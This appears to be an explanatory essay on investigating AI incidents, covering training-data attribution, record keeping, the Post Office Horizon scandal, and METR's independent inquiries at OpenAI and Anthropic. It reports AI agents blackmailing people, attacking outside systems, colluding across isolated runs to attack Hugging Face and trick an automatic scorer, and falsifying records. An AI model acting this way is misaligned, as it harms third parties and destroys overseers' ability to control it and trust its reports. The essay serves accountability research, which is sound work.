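| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices | Misaligned choices on topics the added documents didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
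| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

So pretraining text about AI can affect how a model behaves. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, favourable as well as hostile, so the drop from 45% to 31% can't be attributed solely to removing stories about evil machines. Adding such stories made no difference on the other topics. After post-training, the model pretrained on more of them made fewer misaligned choices than the one pretrained on ordinary web text.

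Anthropic made a stronger claim on social media than in its research posts. It said the original source of Claude's behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted by Palat in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The experiments show that such text could have contributed, but not that it was the source. Similar behaviour can also have another origin. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces blackmail by a version of Google's Gemini in the same kind of scenario largely to the "teacher" model behind its fine-tuning examples.

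### Why some behaviours are easier to trace

OpenAI could search for the word "goblin" in responses, reward scores and training data, and compare otherwise similar answers with and without it. Biased reasoning can't be found by searching for one word, so Anthropic needed language models to recognise it. Those models had to judge whether a mild excuse in training was the same behaviour as a severe one in the incident.

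It also matters how widely the cause is spread through the training data. Tülu 3 learned to deny true inventions from about 250 examples, so removing them was a practical test. Nautiyal cites work by Camila Blank and colleagues, who found that a tendency to agree with users was spread so thinly across the preference data that filtering it out would have discarded much of the data. Bhalla and colleagues also found in their experiments that filtering was less reliable for broad traits than other ways of correcting the training.

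The most basic distinction is between behaviour caused by harmful data and behaviour caused by missing data. Every attribution method described here ranks examples in the training set, so it can't identify missing ones, just as a tool that ranks lines of code can't identify a missing line. Both of Anthropic's diagnoses are largely about something missing: alignment environments for Mythos 5, and safety training with tools for the earlier models. Developers can test such a diagnosis by adding what was missing and training again. If the behaviour then fades, they have a remedy but can't be sure of the behaviour's origin, because the same remedy might have worked against several different origins.

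## Records, access and the standard of proof

Investigators need the training data to retrain a model without the suspect portion, and usually only the developer has it. The other methods also depend on evidence that someone kept and that investigators are allowed to see.

Even investigators with strong legal powers can find that the records are gone. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder ran on a two-hour loop, and because nobody switched it off after landing, it recorded over the accident. Boeing could find no paperwork for removing and refitting the panel at its factory, and the factory's security cameras had recorded over the footage from the relevant days. The NTSB still established that four bolts had been missing, partly from a photograph that Boeing employees had sent each other while discussing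 other work. A software failure may leave no such physical traces.

### What a record has to hold

A record is most useful if investigators can use it to rerun the failure. To do that, they need the inputs the system received, the exact version of the software, its internal state, the commands it gave and what the machinery then did, all with synchronized timestamps. US rules for crash recorders in cars used to require only five seconds of data before a crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024 NHTSA decided to extend this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. The longer record will show much more of what led up to a crash, but to settle a dispute like the one over Toyota's throttle, the recorder needs its own connection to the pedal, so that the pedal reading doesn't pass through the suspect computer.

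For an AI agent, the equivalent is a complete transcript, the model's weights, the settings for choosing each word, and a copy of the environment the agent worked in. Investigators who want to trace the behaviour back to training also need the training data, the reward signals and the versions of the model saved during training.

Organizations also have to decide how long to keep these records. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real outside systems in January, during a security exercise. If the company had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would not have found the incident. But keeping everything reduces privacy. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted,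 and OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its promises to users.

Records also need protection against later changes. A common method gives each entry a fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

A hash function computes each log entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, and changing any part of the input changes the output. Altering entry 500 therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one, so an outsider who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the alteration. The method can't detect an entry that was already false when the system wrote it.

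### Who controls the code and the data

The maker usually owns the source code and treats it as a trade secret. A court can order an inspection under strict conditions, as in the Toyota litigation. Inspection can help both sides. In New Jersey, people accused of drunk driving obtained a review of the code in the Alcotest breath-testing machine. The review found a fault that could produce a wrong result when the police took a third breath sample. In 2008 the state's supreme court ordered the fault corrected but accepted the machine as generally reliable, with some safeguards.

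Reading is much less useful when the software is a trained model. Its weights are unreadable and its training data is far too large to go through by hand, so outside investigators need permission to run searches and experiments, often on the developer's own computers. Some of the data may also be personal or licensed, so the developer may not be free to share it.

### Horizon and the presumption that the computer is right

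In the British Post Office scandal, courts relied on a computer system whose faults the accused had little chance of proving. From about 2000, branches recorded their sales and cash in Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches under contract, had to make up the difference if they held less cash than Horizon showed. The Post Office also prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of these cases, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

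Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls in its accounts. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. In 2007 the court held that because he had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He had no lawyer and could not do so. The Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. That rule ended on the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that recommends changes to the law, and courts then presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it had not. In theory, an accused person who produced some evidence of a malfunction could make the prosecution prove that the system was reliable, but Fujitsu held the detailed transaction records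 and the log of known errors where such evidence might be found.

In 2017 a group of sub-postmasters, eventually about 550, took the Post Office to court. Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the technical questions in December 2019, in the Horizon Issues judgment. He found that the first version of Horizon, used until 2010, was not remotely robust, that the second was slightly better but still had many faults, and that the version introduced in 2017 was far more robust. Experts for both sides agreed there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts, and the sub-postmasters' expert put the number at up to 29.

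One of these bugs came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. A sub-postmistress was recording an £8,000 cash delivery, but the screen didn't move on, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times and showed her £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found 112 cases of the same problem in 88 branches, going back five years.

The judge also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied this for years. In the first version of the software, an inserted transaction could look as if the sub-postmaster had entered it, so the accounts alone could not show who had entered it.

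These findings showed that Horizon could have caused shortfalls like those in dispute, but not that it caused any particular one. In a criminal case that can be enough for the defence, because the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the money was really missing. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. In a civil case, a plaintiff like Jean Bookout, who sued Toyota, has to prove that the fault more likely than not caused the harm, so evidence that is enough to clear a criminal defendant may be too weak to win damages.

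Horizon's low error rate, on which the Post Office's defence relied heavily, is a poor guide to whether any one disputed account was correct. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce one account a month, a bug makes one account in 1,000 show a large false shortfall, and dishonest staff cause another 288 large shortfalls a year. The bug would then account for 144 of the year's 432 large shortfalls, or one in three.

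- false shortfalls: 12,000 × 12 × 0.001 = 144
- share of all large shortfalls: 144/(144 + 288) = 1/3

In this invented example, the system is right about 99.9% of accounts, yet a third of the people it appears to incriminate have taken nothing.

### Should courts keep the presumption?

In 2020, Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas criticised the legal presumption that computers work correctly. They argued that all large programs contain faults, and that a program that is usually right can still be wrong on a particular occasion without anyone noticing. In Dalmellington, Horizon multiplied a correct entry by four, and nobody at Fujitsu or the Post Office had recognised the bug in five years. The error was neither obvious nor caused by people entering wrong data, though the Law Commission had assumed that most computer errors are one or the other.

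The case for keeping the presumption that computers work correctly is mainly practical. Bank statements, phone records and breath tests come from computers, and proving each one reliable would take a lot of court time. Defendants could also use the requirement to obstruct sound cases. The old rule requiring such proof often produced little more than a formal certificate, and as systems grew more complex, fewer witnesses could honestly sign one.

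This is a good argument against requiring proof in every case, but it doesn't justify keeping the error log from someone whose conviction depends on the program's arithmetic. In late 2020 Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the party relying on the computer would first disclose its known faults, its audits and its records of changes to the software. That party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence only if these disclosures raised doubts. The first step should take little extra work for a well-run system, because the maker needs those records anyway.

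The Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in January 2025, more than five years after the judgment. It suggested exempting text messages, photographs and breath tests from any change, which would answer much of the practical objection. Correcting past cases has also been slow. A 2024 Act overturned most of the remaining convictions, but not those from prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which administers benefits. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) criticised the department's slow review of its cases against about 100 sub-postmasters.

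### When the maker investigates itself

CrowdStrike, Amazon and Anthropic each wrote the main public account of their own failures. A company's own engineers know the system, already have the data and can begin within minutes, but they also decide where to look and when to stop.

Anthropic's search for attacks on outside systems shows that an honest investigation can miss an incident when it doesn't cover all the records. The company first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them while gathering material for an outside investigation, and they contained a fourth incident, the January attack. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs such as public network addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This second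 search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

So the outside investigation had improved the evidence before it reported anything. Anthropic also published the transcript of the most serious incident, which lets other researchers check its account of that incident, though they can't check the 481 million.

### METR's proposal and its inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that during a hacking test its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 28 July METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a proposal for outside investigations after such incidents (METR, *Updates*).

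According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training, checking whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. They would also assess whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause.

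METR and OpenAI put part of this into practice within days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators had available to them.

| METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Permission to run all the models involved | Free use of OpenAI's models for experiments, worth about $400,000 |
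| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Interviews with staff | Staff answered questions |
| Searches of training data, and retraining without parts of it | Not among the main sources, and earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The first visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the second visit the team clarified how OpenAI had put the datasets together and ran more experiments, and on the third it received a fuller set of transcripts. METR took no payment. There was too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

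The results appeared on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Earlier reports had said that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. This correction affects what developers should change. But the inquiry left out the earlier incidents in training, so it could do little to explain why the models had become willing to act this way, which was the second half of METR's proposal.

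Agents had falsified parts of some of the records the investigators examined, so a log that an agent can influence does not by itself prove what the agent did. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, recommends treating transcripts as untrusted input and protecting the systems that record them as security-critical. Investigators can also compare a transcript with records kept elsewhere. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions in its own forensic analysis.

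OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators were allowed to disclose the terms, and they said they had mentioned every important redaction. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 such quotations. The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

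### The agreement with Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026 contains no report on these incidents, but this is weak evidence that none has appeared, because the list also omits the published report on OpenAI.

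In October Anthropic went further and gave METR researchers access similar to an employee's. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

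### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI likewise cited intellectual property when it limited the quotations.

The amount that Anthropic redacts from outside reviews varies widely. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was published with five redactions, and METR agreed that disclosing those passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review, but Anthropic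 made no redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster.

These are legitimate concerns, but they justify limits on publication much better than limits on access. An investigator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can search training data without revealing it to a competitor. When a company removes the key evidence from the report, readers can't check the investigator's judgement and have to trust it, so it matters more who chose the investigator and who can end the investigation.

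### What air-accident investigators can do

International rules require the country where an air accident happened to open an investigation, and they give its investigators unrestricted access to the wreckage and the flight recorders. In the United States, the NTSB can subpoena documents and testimony. METR has no such powers and depends on each company's consent. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, but it does not require an independent investigation after every serious incident.

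The NTSB also relies on manufacturers, because nobody else knows their aircraft as well. Manufacturers join the investigation as parties and help to establish the facts, but the NTSB writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. In a 2000 study, the research organisation RAND warned that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest, since the parties often expect lawsuits over the same accident. US law reduces that problem a little by barring the NTSB's finding of probable cause as evidence in damages suits.

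Air-accident investigators at the NTSB may listen to the whole cockpit recording, but the law forbids them to release the audio, and they publish only a transcript of the relevant parts. Developers could protect their training methods similarly by letting investigators examine everything and agreeing in advance on the few kinds of detail that stay out of the report.
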